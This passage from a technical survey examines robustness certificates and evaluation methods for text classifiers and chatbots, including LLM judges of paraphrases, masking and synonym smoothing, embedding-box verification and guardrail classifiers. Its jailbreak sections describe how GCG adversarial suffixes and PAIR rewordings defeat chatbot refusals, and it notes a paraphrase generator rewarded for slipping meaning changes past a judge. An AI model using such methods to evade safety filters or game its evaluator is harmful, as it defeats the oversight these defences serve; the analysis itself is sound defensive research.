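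If the same happens with paraphrases, some of the mismatches that disappeared when GPT-5 was added as a judge were real failures on good paraphrases. The rise in agreement with human annotators suggests that other mismatches came from bad paraphrases. The published figures don't separate the two kinds of mismatch.

The simplest reply to the objection is to judge with a different model from the one that wrote the rewrites, as Tran did, or with one from another developer. This prevents a model from judging its own rewrites, but the evidence that self-preference is the main problem is mixed. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that five of six judges favoured their own output, while *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference for a judge's own model family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that judges favoured model-written text in general,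 with no detectable extra preference for their own. These studies concern the quality of texts, not whether two texts mean the same thing. But if models share a bias, switching developers would not remove it, and in Tang and Qu's main experiment the gap appeared with judges from all three developers.

Circularity is a greater risk when the judge's verdicts are used to train the program that writes the paraphrases. Yu and colleagues trained a model to write paraphrases that make another model answer wrongly. A paraphrase received no reward if DeepSeek-V3 classified its meaning as changed, and the highest reward if DeepSeek-V3 accepted it and the answer was wrong. The model could therefore earn the highest reward by changing the meaning in a way DeepSeek-V3 failed to detect. DeepSeek-V3 also checked the paraphrases in the final evaluation, where its pass rate was 4.5 points higher than the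 human annotators'. This gap is small and not necessarily a result of the training. It matters little for Llama-3.1 8B, which failed on 55% of the TruthfulQA questions it had originally answered correctly. For GPT-5, which failed on only 6.2%, false acceptances could account for much of the result.

Human spot checks answer the objection more directly, provided that people read the right pairs. Suppose 3% of the rewrites a judge accepts don't preserve meaning, and a model changes its answer on all of those and on 3% of the good ones. A random sample of accepted rewrites would show the judge to be 97% reliable, yet about half of the changed answers would come from bad rewrites. A sample of only the pairs where the answer changed would reveal this.

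Negative controls, rewrites that the tester knows to be bad, show whether a judge can reject anything. Romanou and colleagues included about 5% deliberately poor paraphrases in the set they gave their human raters, and Tran's excluded perturbations served the same purpose for the judge. Such controls test only for the kinds of error they contain, so a judge that rejects a rewrite with a hidden instruction may still accept one that changes "must" to "should".

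None of these measures recovers valid rewrites that a judge has rejected. To recover them, Tang and Qu recommend sending the items a model flags to human judges instead of deleting them, because many will be valid, and the valid ones are the hard items.

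## Robustness certificates over word and character edits

Judges and raters read rewrites one at a time, but a certificate covers the whole set of permitted rewrites, so that set needs a definition that a proof can use. Most certificates for text define it as every text that differs from the original in at most d words. Counting changed words requires no judgement about meaning, which makes the proofs possible but also lets the set include texts that mean something different.

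### How a masking certificate works

Most of these certificates use randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier's single decision with its most common decision across many randomly altered copies of the input. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, introduce RanMASK, which makes each copy by keeping k of the text's L words, chosen at random, and masking the rest. In their illustration, an attacker has changed "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". The classifier labels three of five masked copies of the altered text positive, one negative and one neutral, so the final decision is positive.

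Suppose an attacker changes d words. A copy that hides all of them is identical to the copy of the original with the same positions hidden, so it gets the same vote. Only copies that show at least one changed word can vote differently, and their share is

Δ = 1 − C(L − d, k) / C(L, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Let p be the share of the original's copies that vote for the winning class, and let β be the same share among only those copies that show a position the attacker will change. At worst the attacker turns all of the latter votes, which leaves the winning class with p − βΔ. The decision cannot change if

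p − βΔ > 1/2.

This example uses a 20-word text, copies that each keep four words, p = 0.95, and β = 1, the most cautious value. There are 4,845 ways to choose the four words. If the attacker changes two words, 3,060 of those choices avoid both, so Δ = 0.37. The winning class keeps at least 0.58 of the vote, and the decision is certified. If the attacker changes three words, only 2,380 choices avoid them all, so Δ rises to 0.51. The guaranteed share falls to 0.44, which is too low for a certificate.

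A better classifier would not extend the certificate to a third changed word, because the guarantee depends on copies that hide every change, and with three changes those are fewer than half. The defender would have to keep fewer words visible in each copy. With three of the 20 visible, a certificate for three changes is possible if p is above 0.90, but the classifier must then recognise the class from three words. Even when each copy shows only one word, Δ is d/L, so no masking certificate can cover a change to half the words or more.

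Longer texts have too many choices of words to try them all, so the defender samples them and uses a lower confidence limit for p. The certificate then holds with high probability. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, explain that the original version of the method, for images, set β to 1, while RanMASK approximates it by p. If p = 0.7 and Δ = 0.25, the cautious value of 1 leaves 0.45 of the vote and the approximation by p leaves 0.525, so only the approximation gives a certificate. But an attacker can choose the words that contribute most to the decision, and for those words β may be higher than p.

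RanMASK certified more than half of the texts in AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, against any change of up to five words, and more than half of the film reviews in SST-2 against any change of up to two. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues improved on this by having a language model fill in the blanks in each copy before it is classified. Their proof still works because the language model receives only the masked copy, so it fills in identical copies the same way. *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank documents.

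### What two changed words can do

The permitted set of a masking certificate contains every text of the same length that differs from the original in at most d positions. If the certificate allows two changed words and the original is "Yesterday the critics did not praise the film", the set includes "Yesterday the critics did also praise the film", which reverses the meaning by changing one word. But it excludes "The critics did not praise the film yesterday", which keeps the meaning but has a different word in all eight positions.

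Deleting "not" moves the next three words forward and leaves the last position empty, which counts as four changes. An attacker who wants to reverse the sentence's meaning within the limit can replace "not" with another word instead. Splitting a word with a space, as one team did in the CheckThat! competition, also shifts everything after it.

Zeng and colleagues had good reason to choose such a broad set, because earlier certificates made the unrealistic assumption that the defender knew which synonyms an attacker would use. A proof that covers every possible replacement covers all the meaning-preserving ones, whatever synonym table the attacker has, along with misspellings such as "fo0tba1l". If the only concern is that a small, meaning-preserving edit might fool the classifier, including texts whose meaning has changed doesn't weaken the guarantee.

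Zeng and colleagues write that people should judge whether a change alters the meaning, and that a rewrite which raters would label differently is not an adversarial example. Their formal definition limits how much similarity a rewrite can lose, but their bound uses only the number of changed words. Two well-chosen changes can reverse the sentiment of almost any short review, so a certificate covering every two-word change to such a review also proves that the classifier gets the reversed version wrong. Limiting only the number of changed words works better for classifying news by topic, since a story about football is usually still about football after five words change.

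### Synonym tables, reordering and deletion

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) restricts the attacker to replacing words with synonyms from a table, but lets every word change at once. Two words count as synonyms if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8 in an adjusted word embedding like the one TextFooler uses.

SAFER's copies contain replaced words instead of blanks. For each word in the input, it draws a random replacement from a list of up to 100 neighbours. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the replacements come from the synonym's list instead, so the vote can change only to the extent that the two lists differ. Let qᵢ be the smallest overlap between the list for word i and the list for any of its synonyms, as a share of the list. The vote for any class then moves by at most

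1 − q₁q₂…q_L.

If ten words have synonyms and each overlap is 0.98, the vote moves by at most 18 percentage points, so a class with 70% of a two-way vote keeps its majority. If each overlap is 0.90, the vote could move by 65 points, and no certificate is possible.

SAFER builds the lists from chains of synonyms. If a chain contains no more than 100 words, all its words share the same list, and swapping one for another has no effect on the vote. This makes certification easy, but it assumes that a synonym of a word's synonym is also similar to the word itself. If the table linked "funny" to "odd" and "odd" to "disturbing", the smoothed classifier could not distinguish "a funny film" from "a disturbing film".

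With BERT as its base, SAFER correctly classified and certified 87.35% of IMDB film reviews against every combination of swaps in its table. With a smaller network on Amazon reviews, the figure was 24.92%. Ye and colleagues expect all the permitted texts to have the same meaning for human readers, but they did not test this. Morris and colleagues arrived at a stricter word-similarity cutoff of 0.9 when they asked readers, although the two embeddings are not identical. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues left SAFER out of their comparison of certified accuracy because its permitted set differs from theirs, so the same percentage would mean something different for each method.

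Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, go beyond substitution, with a separate certificate and measure of distance for each of four operations:

- For synonyms, the distance is the sum of their ranks on each word's list of neighbours. A limit of 200 lets every word in a 50-word sentence become its fourth-closest synonym. It also lets a single word become its 200th closest, if the list is that long.
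- For reordering, it is the total number of places that words move.
- For insertion, it is a distance between embeddings, combined with a limit on how far words move.
- For deletion, it is the number of words removed, with the same kind of limit on movement.

The reordering distance is sometimes larger for a change that preserves meaning than for one that destroys it. Moving "yesterday" to the end of the example sentence gives a distance of 14, because one word moves seven places and seven words move one place each. Swapping "critics" and "film" produces nonsense but gives a distance of only 10.

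For insertions and deletions, Text-CRS randomly shuffles the whole text of each copy before classifying it. The smoothed classifier therefore cannot use word order, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" get the same votes. It can still be highly accurate because the test data are news topics and reviews, where word order contributes little to the label.

The table shows which changes to the example sentence each set can include, given a large enough limit for Text-CRS.

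| Change to "Yesterday the critics did not praise the film" | Keeps the meaning? | RanMASK, two words | SAFER | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "praise" becomes "applaud" | Nearly | Yes | If listed as synonyms | If listed as synonyms |
| "not" becomes "also" | No | Yes | No | Not as a synonym |
| "not" disappears | No | No | No | As a deletion |
| "critics" and "film" change places | No | Yes | No | As a reordering |
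| "yesterday" moves to the end | Yes | No | No | As a reordering |
| "The film got no praise from critics yesterday" | Yes | No | No | Not as any single operation |

The main results table for Text-CRS reports certified accuracy by operation and noise level but gives no distance, so readers can't tell from it how large a change the certificates cover. Separate graphs show certified accuracy falling as the distance grows, then dropping abruptly to zero.

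Zhang, Hong and colleagues also asked ChatGPT whether rewrites from five attacks were similar in meaning to their originals. All the rewrites had passed an embedding threshold and fooled a classifier, and ChatGPT judged 73% of them similar on average. The researchers say these texts deceived ChatGPT and take the figure as a sign of a serious threat. The embedding threshold may have wrongly accepted the other 27%. When the researchers tested their smoothed classifiers on attack texts, they still treated the original's label as correct for every text.

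### CluCERT

In *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a language model first shortens the input to its most important words. The theorem covers any text that differs from this shortened input in at most d words, whether or not the new words are synonyms. The program uses WordNet and embedding similarity only to choose which altered copies of the shortened input vote. It hides some of the remaining words, fills the gaps with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by their embeddings and counts only the votes from the largest group.

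The proof also has a gap. It assumes that if a copy hides every changed word, the copies of the original and the rewrite are identical. That holds when the hidden words are left blank or filled in by a model that doesn't see them. But CluCERT replaces them with their synonyms. If the original has "good" in a hidden position and the rewrite has "bad", the first copy might receive "fine" and the second "poor". The copies then differ, and the bound no longer follows.

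Shortening the text also weakens the guarantee. Changing one word in the full text could make the language model keep different words, so one change might become several in the shortened version. An approximation in the formula weakens the guarantee further. Wang, Jin and colleagues replace the factor for the worst case over all permitted changes with p, assuming that the classifier's vote is roughly independent of which words are visible.

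The reported average certified distance is 3.51 words for AG News, 1.58 for SST-2 and 1.16 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A larger distance is not obviously better for maths problems, because changing one word, such as "three apples" to "five apples", usually changes the correct answer.

### A "semantic" distance that counts tokens

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies masking to chatbots. Its method, called Certified Semantic Smoothing, divides a prompt into the user's message and a fixed part, such as the developer's instructions and formatting. It then makes copies of the prompt, each with the whole fixed part but only some of the message's tokens, and uses a vote across the copies to decide whether the model should refuse.

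Cheng and colleagues measure change by "Semantic ℓ0 distance", the number of positions in the user's message where the tokens differ. "Semantic" refers to the part of the prompt where the method counts changes, and the calculation doesn't consider meaning. If each word is one token, "Tell me how to build a bomb" is three changes from "Tell me how to bake sourdough bread". A valid certificate that the model refuses everything within three token changes of the first request would therefore also prove that it refuses the second, which is harmless.

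A more basic problem is that the published certificates use a weaker condition than their proof requires. Let ρ be the share of copies that hide all the changed tokens. The proof requires the winning class to lead the other by more than 2 − 2ρ, which amounts to the RanMASK condition with β = 1, but the theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ.

Cheng and colleagues recommend showing 70% of the message's tokens. A single changed token then appears in 70% of the copies, so the proof requires a lead of 1.4. Because a lead cannot exceed 1, the proof certifies no changes at this setting. The paper nevertheless reports a median certified distance of eight tokens and a certified accuracy of 73.5% at a distance of five.

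Even the weaker printed condition could not produce a distance of eight tokens. At the stated confidence level, a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies meets that condition only if ρ is above about 0.000069. With eight changed tokens, ρ is at most 0.3⁸, or about 0.000066. Another table in the paper gives an average of 14.6 tokens for the same setting.

Showing the model 10% of the tokens would allow valid certificates for about six changes in a long message. But the model then scores only 34.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 67.9% when it sees 70% of the tokens.

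The defence may still work in practice. Cheng and colleagues report that it cut the success rate of GCG, a known gradient-based attack, from 84.2% to 1.2%. This result doesn't depend on the proof.

### SmoothLLM's premise about jailbreaks

The jailbreaking attack GCG typically adds a string of apparent gibberish, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that these suffixes are fragile. Without a defence, GCG succeeded in 98% of attempts against the chatbot Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. Changing 10% of the suffix's characters with some kinds of random edit reduced both figures to below 1%.

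SmoothLLM makes N copies of the whole prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and gets a reply to every copy. A checker marks each reply as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns a reply that agrees with the majority. If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability α, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over all t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

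With ten copies and α = 0.8, this is 99.4%. With α = 0.4, it is 37%.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix are changed and succeeds otherwise. Then α is the probability that the random edits change at least k characters of the suffix, which can be calculated from the lengths of the prompt and suffix and the number of edits. This guarantee gives the probability of stopping one particular prompt, provided that its suffix is k-unstable, whereas a masking certificate covers a set of rewrites around a prompt.

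The premise that an attack suffix is k-unstable is very unlikely to be literally true. It requires every suffix of the same length that differs from the original in at least k characters to fail, yet automated attacks can generate many working suffixes for one request. Random edits would almost never turn one working suffix into another, so the defence can succeed even if its premise is false. Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying" and cite the measured fragility of suffixes as support.

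Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, replace the strict premise with a probability. Given that the random edits have changed at least k characters of the suffix, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. This gives

α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(the edits change at least k characters of the suffix).

They tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that attack success declined gradually with the number of changed characters, k, and levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered random edits, they fitted the curve 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013. In their worked example, an organisation accepts an ε of 0.05. The curve falls below that at k = 6, and ten copies are then enough for the required 95% chance of stopping the attack.

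An organisation can't always choose ε freely. When the edits changed a run of adjacent characters instead, the fitted curve levelled off at 4.3%, so no value of k would achieve an ε of 0.04. The estimate also comes from known attacks, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the fitted values may not carry over to other attacks or models. A new jailbreak could be much less sensitive to typos, and the defender couldn't tell this from the old data.

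### Paraphrase

Robey and colleagues tested one such attack, PAIR, which uses a language model to reword a harmful request until the target complies. Its prompts are therefore ordinary language. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success against GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29, but only halved it against Vicuna and GPT-4. A story that persuades a model to answer can work despite a few misspellings because the model can still read it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra likewise say that PAIR needs a higher k than GCG for the same ε.

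More noise also damages the request, so it is not a simple remedy. When Robey and colleagues changed 20% of the characters, models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some automatic checkers counted those replies as jailbreaks. Changing even 5% of characters lowered Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%. The researchers conclude that the edits should be light enough for the prompt to keep its meaning, but they set the level by experiment and do not separately check that the meaning is preserved.

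Masking certificates cannot cover a paraphrase that changes more than half the words. "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?" and "What removes a red wine stain from white cloth?" have no word in the same position, so a certificate for the first question cannot cover the second, whatever the choice of k or classifier. Under a distance that allowed for insertions and deletions, "red wine" would line up in the two questions, but most of the other words would still differ.

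Robey and colleagues suggest, as future work, using paraphrases instead of random typos. A system could paraphrase each prompt many times and take a vote, which might well be a good defence. To certify it by the same argument, the defender would have to bound how much the random paraphrases of the original prompt overlap with those of every permitted rewrite. RanMASK calculates this overlap by counting positions, and SAFER does so by comparing two lists of words. With a language model as the paraphraser, the defender would first have to decide which rewordings to permit, then find a bound that holds for all of them.

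## Robustness certificates over regions of pixel and embedding space

If a system turns its input into numbers, a certificate can define the permitted inputs as a region around those numbers instead of limiting the number of edits. One proof can then cover every point in the region. Researchers developed this approach for images, where the numbers are pixel brightnesses, and have since applied it to text by drawing regions around embeddings.

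### Digits that change within the certified distance

Let x be an image whose pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The usual permitted set is

T(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }.

A common way to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every image in T(x) is to send ranges through the network instead of single values. Each pixel starts with the range xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and a program computes the lowest and highest values each later unit could take. If the lowest possible score for the original class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no image in T(x) can change the decision.

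In 2019, Huan Zhang and others published a classifier with such proofs for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Its certified accuracy at ε = 0.4 is 87%, which means that for 87% of the test images, it provably gives the original label to every image in the permitted set. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues checked whether people would also keep seeing the same digit.

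The researchers drew 100 test images at random. For each one, a program searched for a training image of a different digit that closely matched it after small rotations, shifts and changes of size. The program then moved every pixel's value towards that image's by at most 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A digit counted as changed if at least 70% of raters chose the same new digit.

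By that standard, 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones had become different digits. Careless rating can't explain this, because all the raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. The certified classifier gave the original label to 96% of the program's images, but it matched people's labels on only 63% of them. It matched people's labels on 12% of the handmade images, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

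A more robust classifier would have done no better. Even one that never changed its answer within the permitted set could agree with people only on images where they still saw the original digit, so its score could not exceed about the same two figures.

The proof is correct, but like the certificates over word edits, it shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same, not that the image still shows the same digit. At ε = 0.4 the digit often changes, because white pixels can fade from 1 to 0.6 while black ones brighten from 0 to 0.4, which is enough to nearly erase one stroke and faintly draw another.

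Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, show how a classifier can be accurate on ordinary digits and still miss changes that turn one digit into another. Suppose the classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white, with the cutoff at 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding loses little. A change of 0.4 can't push a fully black or white pixel past the cutoff, so the classifier is also very robust. But a stroke drawn at a brightness of 0.4 disappears in the rounding, so a 1 and a 4 that people easily tell apart can become the same image.

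Jacobsen and colleagues use the term excessive invariance for this failure to respond to a change that matters for the task. Ordinary test data won't reveal it, because MNIST contains few digits with faint extra strokes. Excessive invariance can even help a classifier score well on this data. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether an MNIST image is an 8, and that small changes barely affect that number, although it is presumably a poor guide to handwritten 8s in general.

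A smaller ε helps only partly. At ε = 0.3, people still saw a new digit in 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones. On images altered by 0.3 or more, classifiers trained to resist changes of up to 0.2 agreed with people less often than an undefended classifier did. On the program's successful changes at 0.4, the undefended classifier matched people's new labels 51% of the time, compared with 8% for Binary-ABS, a robust classifier that had scored 60% against attacks at that distance.

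Attacks can also change what an image shows at distances far below 0.4, including those commonly used for photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the customary limit is 8/255, or about 0.03. From a small study with human raters, they estimate that roughly 10% of the attack images within that limit no longer fit their original label, so people would score only about 90% on the benchmark. The best classifier in the study scored 74%, so most of its errors were still real, but a classifier that labels images as people do could not reach 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues ran attacks, not proofs, but a certificate at the same distance would cover the same images.

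Tramèr and colleagues altered a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways, once by replacing the bird with a pineapple and once by adding random noise. The two changes are equally large when measured by the straight-line distance between pixel values, yet nobody can see the noise. A better measure of distance might help. An ideal one would place each image closer to every image with the same label than to any image with a different label.

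They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Anyone who had one could store a single example of each class and give every new image the label of its nearest example, without error. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an ideal distance, equal to 0 for two images with the same label and 1 otherwise. The result applies only to perfect distances, so a tester can still choose a region small enough that labels rarely change inside it, though it will leave out many harmless changes.

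### The embedding gap

Text classifiers often work in two steps. A model E computes the embedding E(s) of a sentence s, and a smaller network N classifies that embedding. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs, can show that N gives the same answer at every point in a region around E(s).

Unlike the points in a region of pixel space, which are all images that someone can look at, most points in a region of embedding space are not the embedding of any sentence. Nobody can read off which sentences, if any, fall inside the region. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap, a term they also use for cases where E places sentences with different meanings close together. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) treats the gap as a general problem in verification, since people care about properties of real inputs,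 while a verifier handles only the numbers that reach the network.

Casadio and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that must disclose that it isn't human when a user asks, as several proposed laws would require. Its developer could put a small classifier in front of the chatbot to catch such questions, and would like a proof that covers their many wordings. To decide how large a region the proof should cover, the developer has another chatbot, Vicuna, rephrase messages such as "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna turned this one into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. If the region contains both sentences, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier treats both as questions about identity, which is wrong for Vicuna's version.

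How much this matters depends on which class the region is for. In the chatbot example, the mistake causes an unnecessary disclosure. If the region is supposed to contain only safe messages, the filter will provably let through any dangerous message inside it.

### Provable regions and useful regions

Casadio and colleagues studied regions of embedding space using 3,400 questions about whether a chatbot is human and 989 medical queries. They measured the share of regions in which a verifier could prove that a small network gives the same answer throughout, and the share of automatically generated rewordings whose embeddings fell inside a region.

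| Regions | Chatbot questions: regions proved | Chatbot questions: rewordings inside | Medical queries: regions proved | Medical queries: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube around each sentence, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube around each sentence, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around each sentence and some rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
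| One box around nearly the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify because they contain almost nothing. Only 10 of 11,209 rewordings of the medical queries fell inside one. Publishing only the 97.86% figure would mean reporting a result that Casadio and colleagues call "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Boxes fitted to a sentence's rewordings did better than cubes. For the chatbot questions, they had about the same average volume as the larger cubes but contained more rewordings, and the verifier could prove slightly more of the boxes.

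The shares of rewordings in the table count every region, including those without a proof, so proofs cover far fewer than 47.67% of the rewordings of the chatbot questions. A missing proof doesn't always mean that the network changes its answer, because this verifier relies on approximations. A more exact verifier raised the share of boxes proved from 1.80% to 11.69% for the chatbot questions and from 50.09% to 61.57% for the medical queries.

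Training the network to give one answer throughout each box raised the shares further. In the final experiments, which added rewordings by Vicuna, the best networks had proofs for 21.89% of the chatbot boxes and 73.47% of the medical ones. The proved boxes contained 21.65% and 70.6% of the rewordings, respectively. These last figures are probably weak evidence about new wordings, because the rewordings in the medical test appear to be the ones that defined the boxes, since their numbers match, and a box always contains the points used to draw it.

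The training also made the networks flag too many sentences. With one embedding model, the network caught 99.8% of the questions about identity, up from 87.3%, but only 60.2% of the sentences it flagged were such questions, down from 96.7%. With the embedding model that gave the most proofs, that share fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. This resembles the excessive invariance of the digit classifiers, and a likely cause in both cases is that the regions contained inputs with other meanings. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a similar trade-off for single words, where certified training against synonym swaps made text classifiers more likely to miss a swap to an antonym.

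### Counting the wrong sentences inside

A box drawn around rewordings that change the original meaning will include wrong meanings even if the embedding model is perfect. Casadio and colleagues therefore had two annotators compare 290 rewrites with their originals. The annotators judged that 88% and 85% of the rule-based edits to the chatbot questions, such as typos and changes of word order, kept the label. For Vicuna's rewordings of the same questions, the figures were 78% and 70%.

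The two annotators often disagreed about whether a rewrite kept its label (intraclass correlation 0.29), but agreed moderately on similarity in meaning. In one pair, the original question was whether having feelings would make "you" a computer or a human, and the rewrite was the same question about "it". Both annotators rated the two as close in meaning, but neither thought the rewrite still called for the chatbot to disclose what it is.

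Even a modest error rate can leave many boxes with at least one mislabeled rewording, because each box surrounds several. The annotators marked 20% and 24% of Vicuna's versions of the chatbot questions as definitely having the wrong label. If a box includes four such versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one has the wrong label is between 59% and 67%.

Casadio and colleagues' own measure, the embedding error, gives a much more reassuring result. It is the share of regions that contain at least one embedded sentence from another class. The error was zero for the medical queries in every experiment and at most 0.09% (3 boxes out of 3,400) for the chatbot questions. They conclude that the problem exists but doesn't appear to be severe.

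Two features of the calculation make the figure low. It counts errors only in boxes with a proof but divides by all 3,400 boxes. Only about 744 had a proof in that experiment, so the rate among them was about 0.4%. More importantly, the sentences "from another class" were all rewordings of sentences that the dataset had already labelled as something else. A rewording of a genuine identity question keeps the original's label even if it no longer asks about identity, so Vicuna's question about taking pleasure in conversation would not count as an error. The measure detects unrelated sentences that fall inside a region, but it does not test whether the rewordings used to draw the region were valid.

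Some of the errors it does detect may not be real. For example, the dataset labels "are robot you you a" as not asking about identity, apparently because the string is ungrammatical. The rules for making rewordings also scramble word order, so almost the same string could be a permitted version of "are you a robot".

### A region built from harmful prompts

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) apply the box method to guardrail classifiers, which filter harmful prompts or replies. They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. To define "harmful", they ran each classifier on 10,000 records from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hateful text, and saved the list of numbers it computes in its last layer before producing a score.

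Call that list x. The score is

f(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and the classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold τ. The region is a box in which each number xᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ, set by the lowest and highest values among the harmful records. The researchers first rotate the coordinates so that the box fits more tightly. This doesn't change any score, because they rotate the weights in the same way.

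To certify the box, they need the lowest score anywhere inside it. Since σ always rises with z, the lowest score occurs where z = w · x + b is lowest. And since z is a sum with one term per coordinate, each term can take its lowest value separately, at lᵢ if the weight is positive and at uᵢ if it is negative. This gives

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If σ(z_min) > τ, the classifier flags every point in the box. If not, the worst corner is a point in the box that the classifier does not flag. The check is exact and takes one pass through the coordinates, but it covers only the last layer and not the rest of the network, which turns the text into x.

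The researchers tried a single box around all the records and several smaller boxes around clusters of them. They used two thresholds, one that best balanced missed harm against false alarms on a small evaluation set and one low enough to catch all 100 harmful records in that set. They found a counterexample for all three classifiers, with one box or several and at either threshold.

They also modelled the harmful records as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which have no hard edges. If component c has weight π_c, mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, then its values of z follow a normal distribution with mean m_c = w · μ_c + b and variance s_c² = wᵀΣ_c w. The share of the mixture that the classifier flags is

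Σ π_c [1 − Φ((ln(τ / (1 − τ)) − m_c) / s_c)], summed over all components,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the balanced threshold, this coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. At the lower threshold it was 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for BERT, while Llama's two thresholds were the same. The gains were expensive. At the lower threshold, BERT also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless records in the evaluation set, and GPT-2 flagged 83.

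Kezins and colleagues call these percentages probabilistic certificates, but they depend on harmful text following the fitted distribution. At the balanced threshold, Llama caught all 100 harmful records in the evaluation set and GPT-2 caught 85, although GPT-2 ranked ahead of Llama under the fitted Gaussians. The small sample could explain part of the discrepancy, and so could the Gaussian fitted for Llama, which ignored correlations between coordinates. Counting how many of the 10,000 records score above the threshold would estimate the same quantity without assuming the shape of the distribution.

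The test region also depends partly on the classifier being tested. If the classifier misclassifies a new kind of harmful prompt as harmless, the prompt's embedding will probably lie among those of harmless text, outside the region. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no guarantee about kinds of harm missing from the records, such as instructions for weapons or encouragement of self-harm.

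### Whether a bad corner is a safety failure

The worst corner is a list of numbers that, the researchers explain, cannot be turned back into a prompt. A two-number example shows why this matters. Let the weights be (1, −2) and the bias 1.5, so z = x₁ − 2x₂ + 1.5, and let the score threshold be 0.5. Two known harmful prompts, at (0, 0) and (1, 1), have z values of 1.5 and 0.5. Their scores are 0.82 and 0.62, so the classifier flags both.

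The smallest box around them is a square whose other corners are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The formula gives z_min = 0 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.5 at (0, 1), where the score is 0.38. The box fails even though the classifier caught every harmful prompt supplied.

That corner is a safety failure only if some harmful prompt maps to it or close by. Perhaps no text does, because the corner combines the first number of one prompt with the second number of the other, and the two numbers may not vary independently in real text. If harmless text maps there, the low score is correct. This is a real possibility in the study by Kezins and colleagues, where the single box for GPT-2 had a precision of only 56% on held-out records. The "harmful" region therefore contained many harmless records, which a good classifier should not flag.

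A tighter region removes the counterexample in the small case. The tightest convex region around two points is the line segment between them, where x₁ and x₂ both equal some t from 0 to 1. There z = 1.5 − t, which never falls below 0.5, so the classifier flags the whole segment. Because z is linear, its lowest value over the tightest convex region around any number of prompts always occurs at one of the prompts, so verifying that region gives the same result as scoring the prompts one by one. When a box fails, either the classifier misses one of the prompts inside it, which an ordinary test would show, or the only counterexamples lie in the extra space that the box adds.

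Kezins and colleagues found that their classifiers missed some of the prompts used to build the regions. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below the thresholds, so a single box around all 10,000 records was bound to fail, whatever its corners scored. The smaller boxes might have left those prompts out, since the clustering method can set outliers aside. The researchers say the low scores confirm that the counterexamples aren't just a product of the boxes' shape. The scores show that the classifiers let real hateful text through, but they aren't evidence that any harmful text lies near the worst corners.

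With more coordinates, the worst corner moves much further from real text. The standard smaller version of BERT has 768 numbers in its last layer. Suppose they are uncorrelated and contribute equally to z, and the box extends three standard deviations from the average in each. Then z at the worst corner is 3 × √768, or about 83, standard deviations below its average. To reach that corner, a prompt would have to be extreme in all 768 coordinates at once, always in the direction that lowers the score.

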